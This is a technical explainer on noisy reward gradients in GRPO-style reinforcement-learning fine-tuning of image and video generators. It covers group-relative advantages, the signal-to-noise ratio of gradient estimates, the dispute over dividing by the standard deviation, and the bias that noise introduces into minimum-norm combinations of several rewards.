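# Noisy reward gradients in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of generative models, and what smoothing does to the update

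## What is a reward gradient, and how does it change a generative model?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adjusts a generative model that has already learned from a large collection of text, images or video. The model produces new samples, a scoring program grades them, and an optimiser shifts the model's parameters to make samples like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward gradient is the direction of that shift. The optimiser computes it from a few dozen or a few hundred samples at a time, so it is a noisy estimate of the direction that an unlimited supply of samples would give. Many training runs use several scores at once, so the optimiser must reconcile several noisy gradients. A common remedy for the noise is an exponential moving average, a running average that gives more weight to recent values.

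The technique moved from language models to image generators and spread quickly. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), research since mid-2025 has extended it to video, speech enhancement, 3D objects and robot control. Most of the examples below are images because the multi-reward problem is easiest to see in image generators.

### From noise to a score

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a picture in steps. During ordinary training, the program takes a clean image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and blends the two:

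$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). A neural network with parameters $\theta$ learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction in which the blend moves as $t$ grows. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in steps. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available model with 2.5 billion parameters that takes 40 steps by default.

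A reward model is any program that turns an image and its prompt into a number. Some are simple rules. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct lettering by counting the character edits that separate the text in the image from the text in the prompt, dividing by the length of the requested text, and subtracting the result from one. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75. Other reward models are neural networks, such as PickScore, which learned from people's choices between pairs of images for the same prompt. A rollout is one sample that the current generative model produces during training for the reward models to score.

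### The policy gradient

The goal is to raise the average reward of the model's samples. Differentiating the reward itself is often impossible: Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the size of the compressed image file as one of their rewards, and a file size has no useful derivative. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the model's own probabilities ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model). If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability of generating sample $x$, then $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, and therefore

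$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, r(x) \;=\; \sum_x p_\theta(x)\; r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's outputs, so we can estimate it by generating samples. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta$ is zero. Practitioners can therefore replace the raw reward with an advantage $A$, which measures how much better a rollout scored than others for the same prompt.

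For a diffusion model the probability of a picture is hard to compute, but Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a separate random decision with a known bell-curve distribution. For one rollout $i$ and prompt $c$, the gradient is

$$g_i = A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

and for a batch of $B$ rollouts the optimiser averages them and takes a small step of size $\eta$:

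$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \hat g$$

At each step the network proposes a mean $\mu_\theta$ and the sampler adds Gaussian noise. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mu_\theta$ points from the mean toward the sampled point. The update therefore moves the mean toward that point if the final image has a positive advantage, and away from it if the advantage is negative. Only the final image receives a reward, so the same advantage multiplies the gradient at every step.

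### The group-relative advantage

An advantage needs a standard of comparison. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models solving mathematics problems, dispenses with that network. It generates a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and compares each with its peers:

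$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model draws four images for one prompt and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the population standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely, and it gives the highest and lowest scores three times the weight of the middle two. The image that scored 0.6 becomes more likely only because its score is above the group mean, and in a group of better images it would have a negative advantage. Real groups are larger, such as the 64 answers per question in the *DeepSeekMath* run. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than other methods, since the advantage depends entirely on the comparison within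 the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives four images with nearly equal scores of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 exactly the same advantages as the four above. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drops the division because it gives extra weight to prompts that are so easy or so hard that all the scores lie close together. Most methods keep it.

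GRPO's full objective also multiplies the advantage by the ratio between the step's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that generated the sample. It clips this ratio so that one batch cannot move the model too far, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the current model generated the samples, the ratio equals one and the objective reduces to the plain policy gradient plus the penalty, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains.

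### Scoring the path or scoring the picture

Two families of estimator are now in use, and they differ in what stands in for the log-probability.

Trajectory-based methods keep the whole path from noise to picture and compute the probability of each step. Black and colleagues introduced this approach for diffusion models with DDPO. Flow-matching models usually use a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise into the same picture, so its steps have no usable probabilities. Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by adding noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the distribution of partly denoised images unchanged. They also cut the path to 10 steps during training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method raised accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects, from 63% to 95%, and accuracy in rendering text from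 59% to 92%. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, applied nearly the same method to both diffusion and flow-matching models, for images and video. Users of the finished model normally go back to the deterministic sampler. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the difference in reward between the two samplers and found that it narrowed as training went on.

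Forward-process methods discard the path. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, take only the finished picture, blend it with fresh noise as in ordinary training, and ask the network to predict the velocity again. Their loss for one picture at one noise level is

$$\ell = r\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm s\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

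Here $v$ is the true velocity, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the picture, and $s$ is a strength setting. The reward enters through the weight $r$, which lies between 0 and 1. *MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one image model on five rewards and uses $r = \tfrac12 + A/(2A_{\max})$, with $A_{\max} = 5$. The four images above would get weights of 0.37, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.63. Training pushes the network from the old prediction toward the velocity that leads to this picture when the weight is high, and the opposite way when it is low.

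Multiplying out the squares shows what the loss does. In the two branches the squared terms have the same sign and combine with weight $r + (1-r) = 1$. The cross terms have opposite signs and combine with weight $r - (1-r) = 2r - 1 = A/A_{\max}$. This leaves

$$\ell = s^2\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}\|^2 \;-\; 2s\,\frac{A}{A_{\max}}\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})\cdot(v - v_{\text{old}}) \;+\; \text{const}$$

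and, with $J$ for the derivative of the network's prediction with respect to its parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \underbrace{2s^2 J^{\top}(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})}_{\text{pull toward the old policy}} \;-\; \underbrace{2s\,\frac{A}{A_{\max}}\,J^{\top}(v - v_{\text{old}})}_{\text{proportional to the advantage}}$$

When the optimiser subtracts this gradient, the first part pulls the network back toward the model that made the samples. This part is the same for every reward because it does not contain the advantage. The second part moves the network toward the velocity of a better-than-average picture and away from that of a worse-than-average one. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, group the terms of the loss slightly differently and get the same weight, $2r - 1$.

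Zheng and colleagues do not strictly compute a policy gradient, because their loss contains no log-probability, but their DiffusionNFT gradient is closely related to one. Choi, Zhu and colleagues explain that the negative of the velocity-matching error approximates the log-probability of a finished picture. While the network still matches the old model, multiplying the gradient of this approximation by the advantage gives the second part of the DiffusionNFT gradient, up to a constant factor. Zhao and colleagues accordingly call their DiffusionNFT gradients policy gradients.

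The forward-process route uses less memory and compute because it stores no paths and works with fast deterministic samplers. Zheng and colleagues reached a GenEval score of 0.98 within about 1,000 training steps, where Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. They were testing their own method, but Choi, Zhu and colleagues varied the objective, the probability estimate and the sampler separately and also found that estimating from the finished picture mattered most.

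### Why one reward is rarely enough

A model trained on one score tends to improve that score at the expense of qualities the score doesn't measure. Xue and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX on HPS-v2.1, a model of human preference, and the pictures came to look unnatural and "oily". The preference score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, while GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added CLIP score, which measures how well picture and prompt match, as a second reward, GenEval rose to 0.687 and the preference score still reached 0.343. The failure can be more drastic in video. Choi, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator on rewards for text match, visual quality and motion quality, and the videos nearly stopped moving, with a benchmark measure of motion dropping from 54 to 3. Adding a reward that measured motion directly, in a mixture that also included a human-preference score,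 raised the benchmark measure to 75.

The simplest way to use several rewards is to add their scores, but different reward models use different scales. Suppose the four images from before score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the first reward, and a second reward ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27. The sums are 0.50, 0.69, 0.88 and 1.07, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for the first reward alone. If the advantages are instead computed for each reward and then added, the two sets cancel and the update is zero. Xue and colleagues add advantages rather than scores because of such differences in scale.

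A third option is to compute a separate gradient for each reward, using the same rollouts but different advantages. Zhao and colleagues argue for this because they see many rollouts as "specialist samples", informative for some rewards and irrelevant to the rest. For instance, a picture of a cat without any text is uninformative for a reward that scores lettering. When the rewards are summed, the irrelevant scores dilute the useful one.

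Zhao and colleagues prove that, for the DiffusionNFT loss, combining separate per-reward gradients with fixed weights gives exactly the same update as a single backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) on a blended advantage. The weights $\alpha_k$ must be non-negative and sum to one, and no advantage may exceed $A_{\max}$, a limit that Zhao and colleagues never saw exceeded in training. The pull toward the old policy is the same in every gradient, so it keeps its full strength in the weighted sum, and the other parts add up to one term with the advantage $\sum_k \alpha_k A_k$. Separate gradients do make it possible to choose the weights after looking at the gradients. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights that make the combined vector as short as possible, called a minimum-norm combination, and then smooth them with an exponential moving average. This requires one backward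 pass for each reward. With five rewards and fresh weights at every step, training ran at 0.56 times the speed of the summed-score version.

Their results let us roughly separate the effect of normalising before adding from the effect of adapting the weights. Training used all five rewards. GenEval and OCR (the lettering reward) are specialist rewards, and the other three are general-purpose.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore |
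|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 0.237 |
| Scores added first | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Separate advantages, equal fixed weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 | 0.272 |
| Separate gradients, adaptive weights | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.355 | 0.283 |

Adding the scores first nearly matched the adaptive method on GenEval but achieved only about half of its gain on PickScore, which fits poorly with the idea that summing mainly harms the specialist rewards. Equal weights on separate advantages closed the PickScore gap and most of the HPSv2.1 gap, but GenEval and OCR still scored lower than with the adaptive method. Adaptive weights recovered both specialist rewards with no real loss on the others. Zhao and colleagues report these scores without error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that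 much of the benefit for the two human-preference scores comes from normalising each reward before adding, and that choosing weights from the gradients mainly helps the specialist rewards.

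## Why are the gradient estimates for individual rewards noisy?

The true reward gradient is an average over every prompt and every picture the model could produce, but a training step works from a small sample of them. Fresh prompts and fresh random numbers would give a different vector each time. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the length of the true gradient $g$ with the typical length of the error in its estimate $\hat g$:

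$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of the estimate, summed over all parameters. *SPEED-RL* (2025), a method for choosing training problems for language models, uses a ratio of this kind because the expected improvement from a single step approaches zero as the ratio does.

### What the ratio means for direction

At an SNR of 0.01 the error is ten times as long as the true gradient. In a network with millions of parameters, a random error spread over many directions is almost perpendicular to $g$, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the expected cosine between the estimate and the truth:

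$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}}$$

For an SNR of 0.01, the cosine is about 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. A batch 100 times larger divides the variance by 100, which raises the SNR to 1 and the cosine to about 0.71, or 45 degrees. While the SNR is small, the cosine grows with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the cosine takes four times as many rollouts. If the error lay mostly along a few directions, the cosine would vary widely from batch to batch and the formula would be unreliable.

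We can't observe $g$ directly, but we can compare gradients from two independent batches. Their expected cosine is the square of the formula above, which gives 0.01 at an SNR of 0.01 and 0.5 at an SNR of 1. In *Timestep Weighting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons while fine-tuning a small image generator on several rewards, with a separate gradient for each band of noise levels. The directions agreed within a few bands and only weakly elsewhere. Two bands may agree weakly because their directions are noisy or because the directions are stable but different.

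### Few rollouts, and a baseline from the same group

Suppose a batch has $P$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, derived the exact expected squared error for a simplified GRPO, which compares each rollout with the average of the other rollouts in its group and skips the division by the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{c_1}{P} + \frac{c_2}{PG} + \frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)}$$

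The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies across prompts, $c_2$ measures how much one rollout's contribution would vary even with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ measures the variance added by estimating the baseline from a few rollouts. The derivation is for language models, but it uses only rewards and gradients of log-probabilities, so it should also hold for images generated along a random path.

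With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups give a better baseline but allow fewer prompts. The error is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, so a group of 8 is best when $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, and a group of 64 only when $c_3$ is nearly 4,000 times $c_1$. In Gong and colleagues' measurements on mathematics problems and three synthetic tasks, the best group size varied by task and changed during training.

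*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) fixed each prompt's baseline beforehand from eight separate rollouts so that it would not affect the comparison, then spread the same total number of training rollouts over more or fewer prompts. Using eight rollouts per prompt gave a higher gradient variance than spreading the rollouts over more prompts, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains. The formula predicts this because, without the $c_3$ term, nothing offsets the added variance from using fewer prompts.

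Standard GRPO also includes a rollout's own score in the group mean. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best image scores 0.3 above the group mean of 0.5 but 0.4 above the average of the other three. Gong and colleagues show that including the rollout's own score multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which is three quarters here. This shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so it matters less than the variance.

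Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, estimate how much variance the group statistics add. Their method, SPO, generates one answer per prompt, keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on that prompt as the baseline, and takes the standard deviation from the whole batch. They derived the comparison for language models with answers that are simply right or wrong. With $p$ for the success rate, it reads

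$$\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{GRPO}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{SPO}}} \approx \underbrace{\frac{1+\frac1G}{1+\frac{1}{M+1}}}_{\text{baseline noise}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}}_{\text{information loss}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1+\psi_{\text{group}}}{1+\psi_{\text{batch}}}}_{\text{normalisation noise}}$$

where $M$ is the effective number of past results behind the running estimate, and each $\psi$ is the extra variance that comes from estimating the standard deviation from a limited sample.

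For a group of 8 and a success rate of 0.5, the baseline factor is at most 1.125, reached when the running estimate is perfect. The information-loss factor accounts for groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, so that every advantage is zero. Such groups occur with probability 0.008 here, and the factor is 1.008. Xu and Ding say that normalisation noise dominates in this case but give no value for it.

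Counting the possible outcomes casts some doubt on that. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the centred scores by 2.0 when eight answers split four to four and by 3.0 when they split seven to one. About 72% of the groups with both right and wrong answers split four to four or five to three, where the multiplier is 2.0 or 2.1. Across all groups with both kinds of answer, the multiplier's relative variance is only about 1.3%. It is about 10% for eight scores drawn from a normal distribution and about 57% for four. Normalisation noise may therefore matter more for continuous image scores than for the right-or-wrong answers in Xu and Ding's derivation.

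At a success rate of 0.9 or 0.1, a group of 8 has no signal with probability 0.43, and the ratio rises to about 1.97 even before accounting for normalisation noise. When Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, the share of GRPO's samples in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Some of these groups don't make the gradient estimate less accurate, because, as *SPEED-RL* points out, the true gradient is also zero if the model always succeeds or always fails on a prompt. The estimate loses accuracy on prompts where the model has a small but nonzero chance of success, or of failure, that the group happened to miss.

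### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Researchers disagree about whether dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ does harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that it does for image generators. If we treat $\sigma$ as a constant for the group and leave out GRPO's clipping and drift penalty, $1/\sigma$ multiplies the whole gradient. Reward models often give almost identical scores to similar pictures, so $\sigma$ is tiny and dividing by it turns trivial score gaps into large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this the illusory advantage and blame it for runs in which the scores kept rising while the pictures became oversaturated or unnaturally dark.

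*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of CLIP scores, one spaced 0.010 apart and the other 0.001 apart, which again receive identical advantages. Suppose the reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.001. This error then accounts for about 1% of the variance in the widely spaced group and 80% in the tight one, yet both groups carry the same weight in the update. Rescaling a group's advantages does not change the direction of that group's own gradient. It does harm when the optimiser averages over prompts, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives more weight to the prompts whose score differences are least reliable.

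*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this point more generally. If the reward is a true value plus random error, then $\sigma^2$ is roughly the sum of their variances, and the division amplifies error whenever error makes up most of that sum. In the paper's experiments on language models, removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was learned and noisy, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and exact.

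Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the rewards' standard deviation with an argument about curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step overshoots where curvature is high, so the standard advice is to make the step inversely proportional to curvature. For a question with success rate $p$, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature near the current parameters is at most a constant times this standard deviation, so dividing by it gives each question a step suited to its own curvature. The division multiplies their convergence bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. This makes the bound smaller, and therefore better, if the average is below 0.4, for example if success rates are mostly below 0.2 or above 0.8. In one run with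 a 7-billion-parameter model, the multiplier fell to 0.47.

The proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out sampling noise. It also assumes one correct answer per question, an error-free reward of 0 or 1, and a simplified "log-linear" model in which each answer's score is a linear function of the parameters. The bound for ordinary GRPO also requires gradients from different questions to be perpendicular. They were nearly perpendicular at the start of training and less so later.

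Experiments with real models partly support the argument. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, training accuracy at iteration 300 was about 3 points higher with the division on easy questions and 7 points higher on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training set, the schemes were indistinguishable. On a harder training set the division did better again, though the held-out test in that experiment used a single run.

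The two arguments mostly concern different situations. In Ge and colleagues' model, a small $\sigma$ means that the answer is almost always right or almost always wrong. The true gradient then shrinks at least as fast as $\sigma^2$, so it still goes to zero after division by $\sigma$. With a learned image score, $\sigma$ can be small just because the reward model gives nearly the same score to varied pictures from the generator, and then nothing cancels the factor $1/\sigma$.

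This makes the case against dividing by the standard deviation stronger for learned image scores than for checkable answers. The *Pref-GRPO* experiments do not settle it. Their method replaces scores with the share of pairwise comparisons that each image wins, but still divides by the standard deviation. Its gains could come from more widely spread rewards or from a better judge. Wang and colleagues also concede that clipping or shrinking the advantages would not remove the incentive to exploit a flawed score.

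### One final score for every denoising step

Trajectory-based methods multiply the gradient of every denoising step by the same advantage. The final score depends on the random noise the sampler added at all of the steps, so most of the advantage at any one step reflects noise added at the others. If ten steps contributed equally and independently, each would account for a tenth of the variance in the score. The influence of the other steps averages out over enough rollouts, so using the same advantage for every step adds variance but keeps the expected gradient correct.

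*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* tracks the reward during sampling by predicting the finished picture from each partly denoised one and scoring the prediction. In one pair of rollouts for the same prompt, one predicted score dipped early and recovered, while the other dropped sharply a little later. Both ended near 0.90, so giving every step equal credit reinforced the bad steps along with the good ones. Across 256 prompts, the early steps changed the predicted score most, so the late steps receive an advantage that has little to do with them. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes the same problem, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists several methods built to fix it.

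Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, derive an approximate formula for the extra variance in multi-turn dialogue, where one group baseline serves every turn. The addition is

$$\Delta = \sum_m \mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2\,\big(V(s_m) - b_m\big)^2\Big]$$

where $U_m$ is the gradient of the log-probability of turn $m$, $V(s_m)$ is the expected outcome from the state of the conversation just before that turn, and $b_m$ is the group baseline. Denoising has the same structure. A partly denoised picture that already contains a mistake has a lower expected score than the group mean, and the squared gap adds to the variance of every later step.

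The gap also depends on the reward. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a noisy image whose layout is already fixed with two objects when the prompt asks for one. Every picture finished from that state may score zero, so an object-counting reward no longer distinguishes good later steps from bad ones. By contrast, a reward for fine detail becomes informative only when the picture is nearly clean. Forward-process methods keep no path, but they typically apply one advantage at every noise level, so they have a version of the same problem.

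### Random targets along the path

Trajectory-based estimators have another source of variance, which would remain even if each denoising step received exactly the right credit for the reward. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Advantage Weighted Matching* that, apart from discretisation error, maximising the log-probability of a denoising step is equivalent to ordinary denoising training with a different target. The network learns to predict the direction to the next, slightly cleaner state, which is itself random, instead of the direction to the finished picture. Both targets have the same average, so the best possible network is the same, but the next-state target has a larger variance.

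We can work out how much larger for the blend $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. If the target comes from a cleaner state at level $s$, its average squared size per coordinate is

$$\frac{1}{t^2 - \left(\frac{1-t}{1-s}\right)^2 s^2}$$

This is 7.2 halfway along a ten-step path, with $t = 0.5$ and $s = 0.4$, and 4.0 with the finished picture ($s = 0$). Since the averages are the same, the whole difference is extra variance. Xue, Ge and colleagues trained networks without a reward in controlled tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two collections of small images, and found that the noisier targets slowed convergence.

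Forward-process methods target the finished picture and avoid this penalty, but some randomness remains. DiffusionNFT (Zheng et al.) draws the noise and the noise level at random, so the same picture with the same advantage gives a different gradient on each draw.

### Errors in the reward model

A reward model can also score a picture wrongly. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) studies the simplest case, in which a language model's right-or-wrong reward is sometimes flipped at random. The two kinds of flip have probabilities $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, and together they multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. Flip rates of 10% and 20% therefore leave 70% of the signal. If the variance stays about the same, the SNR falls to 0.7², or roughly half, of its original value, and it takes about twice as many rollouts to make up for it. According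 to the paper's theory, training still improves on the starting model but settles at a strictly lower success rate than with clean rewards.

In image generation, the sampler may add to these errors. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* reports that the random sampler in Flow-GRPO leaves visible noise in the finished images. Reward models were trained on clean images, so their scores for these noisy images are less reliable.

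If a reward model repeatedly makes the same error, such as scoring oversaturated images too highly, every batch gives a gradient toward oversaturation. The SNR may then be high, and a larger batch only estimates the wrong direction more precisely.

### Rewards that no sample in the batch satisfies

Small samples affect specialist rewards most. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their rewards gave little or no useful signal in a batch, especially early in training. This often happened with rewards for exact composition or spatial arrangement, when none of the generated images met the requirement. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 8 images contains no success about two-thirds of the time.

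A formula in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) shows how quickly the signal fades. For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards on language models, and when the noise is large, it gives

$$\text{SNR} \approx G\,T\,\kappa_G(p)\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), $\Delta$ is the difference between the average gradients of successful and failed answers, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance per token. The factor $\kappa_G(p)$ accounts for groups without signal and the division by the standard deviation. For a group of 8, it is about 0.22 when the success rate is 0.5, 0.08 when it is 0.1 and 0.009 when it is 0.01. All else being equal, a reward that one image in a hundred satisfies has an SNR about 25 times lower than one that half of them satisfy.

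Zhao and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of each reward for each prompt, which makes both steadier than if the baseline came from a single group. But if an earlier success has raised the running mean above zero and a whole group then fails, every image in the group gets the same negative advantage. The update moves the model away from all of them equally, with no information about which came closest to succeeding.

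### Why the noise is correlated across rewards

When a model trains on several rewards, all the gradients usually come from the same rollouts, and only the advantages differ. For reward $k$ the estimate is

$$\hat g_k = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n A_{k,i}\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the gradient direction for rollout $i$, the same vector for every reward. If the length of $u_i$ is unrelated to the scores and the SNR is low, the errors in two reward gradients have a cosine roughly equal to the correlation $q$ between their advantages. Two rewards that tend to prefer the same pictures will have errors pointing in similar directions.

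The shared error can swamp the true relation between the gradients. If $c$ is the cosine between the true gradients and both estimates have the same SNR, then

$$\cos(\hat g_j, \hat g_k) \approx \frac{\text{SNR}\cdot c + q}{\text{SNR} + 1}$$

With an SNR of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.6 between the advantages, two rewards with exactly opposite true gradients would have a measured cosine of about 0.58, so they would appear to agree. In DiffusionNFT, the pull toward the old policy adds another shared component once the network has moved away from the model that made the samples. Ma and colleagues compared gradients from independent batches because sharing examples itself makes gradients agree.

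## What does the noise do when several reward gradients are combined?

With fixed weights, the noise does no systematic harm. Let $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ be balancing coefficients, which are non-negative weights that sum to one. The update direction, the single vector along which the optimiser moves the parameters, is then

$$\hat d = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \hat g_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat d] = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathbb{E}[\hat g_k]$$

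The errors make $\hat d$ vary from batch to batch, but its average is the same weighted average of the expected reward gradients. Averaging over rewards also removes some noise. If each of $K$ estimates has variance $V$ and the errors of any two have correlation $q$, their equally weighted average has variance $V(1+(K-1)q)/K$. For five rewards, this is $0.2V$ if the errors are independent but $0.68V$ if their correlation is 0.6, so averaging removes much less noise when the rewards give high scores to the same pictures.

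The trouble starts when the weights themselves depend on the gradients.

### The shortest weighted average

Zhao and colleagues' MARBLE and most of the theory use the minimum-norm combination, the shortest weighted average of the reward gradients. The optimisation literature calls it MGDA (multiple-gradient descent algorithm), and its weights solve the problem

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

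Multiplying out the square leaves only inner products $g_j\cdot g_k$, so for five rewards the solver needs a five-by-five table of numbers, however many parameters the network has. With two gradients the weighted averages form the straight segment between their tips, and the solution is the point of that segment nearest the origin:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}, \qquad \alpha_2 = 1-\alpha_1$$

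If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the nearest point is an end of the segment, so $\alpha_1$ is set to 0 or 1.

This vector improves every reward at once, and Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, gives a short proof. Let $d$ be the shortest vector, and move a small fraction $s$ of the way from $d$ toward any $g_k$. The result is still a weighted average, so it cannot be shorter than $d$:

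$$\|d\|^2 + 2s\, d\cdot(g_k-d) + s^2\|g_k-d\|^2 \ \ge\ \|d\|^2$$

For small $s$ the last term on the left is negligible, which means that $d\cdot(g_k-d)$ cannot be negative, and therefore

$$g_k\cdot d \ \ge\ \|d\|^2$$

A small step of size $\eta$ along $d$ raises reward $k$ by about $\eta\, g_k\cdot d$. The rate $g_k\cdot d$ equals $\|d\|^2$ for rewards with a positive weight and is at least $\|d\|^2$ for the others, so every reward rises unless $d$ is zero. If $d$ is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, from which no small step improves every reward at once.

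### Why noise biases the direction

In practice the solver receives gradients estimated from a batch. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (Liu and Vicente, 2021) studies the method that puts these estimates $\hat g_k$ directly into the same problem. The inequality still holds, but for the estimates, $\hat g_k\cdot\hat d \ge \|\hat d\|^2$, so a direction computed from a batch cannot conflict with any reward gradient from that batch. This is enough to explain why Zhao and colleagues measured no such conflicts for their direction.

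The guarantee for the true gradients is much weaker. If $\xi_k$ is the error in $\hat g_k$, then $g_k\cdot\hat d \ge \|\hat d\|^2 - \|\xi_k\|\,\|\hat d\|$, which ensures an improvement only if the error is shorter than $\hat d$. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.01, the error is about as long as $\hat g_k$, and $\hat d$ is no longer than any of the estimates, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

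The direction is also wrong on average. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* that the weight $\alpha_1$ is a nonlinear function of the noisy gradients, so its average is generally not the weight that the true gradients would give. The solver then multiplies the same noisy gradients by these weights.

One dimension is enough to see the effect. Each gradient is then a single number, and the shortest weighted average is the number closest to zero in the interval between them. Suppose each gradient carries independent noise of +2 or −2 with equal chance. There are four equally likely outcomes:

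| Noise | Estimates if the true gradients are 1 and 1 | Direction | Estimates if the true gradients are 1 and 0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 2 | 2 |
| +2, −2 | 3, −1 | 0 | 3, −2 | 0 |
| −2, +2 | −1, 3 | 0 | −1, 2 | 0 |
| −2, −2 | −1, −1 | −1 | −1, −2 | −1 |
| Average | 1, 1 | **0.5** | 1, 0 | **0.25** |
| Without noise | 1, 1 | **1** | 1, 0 | **0** |

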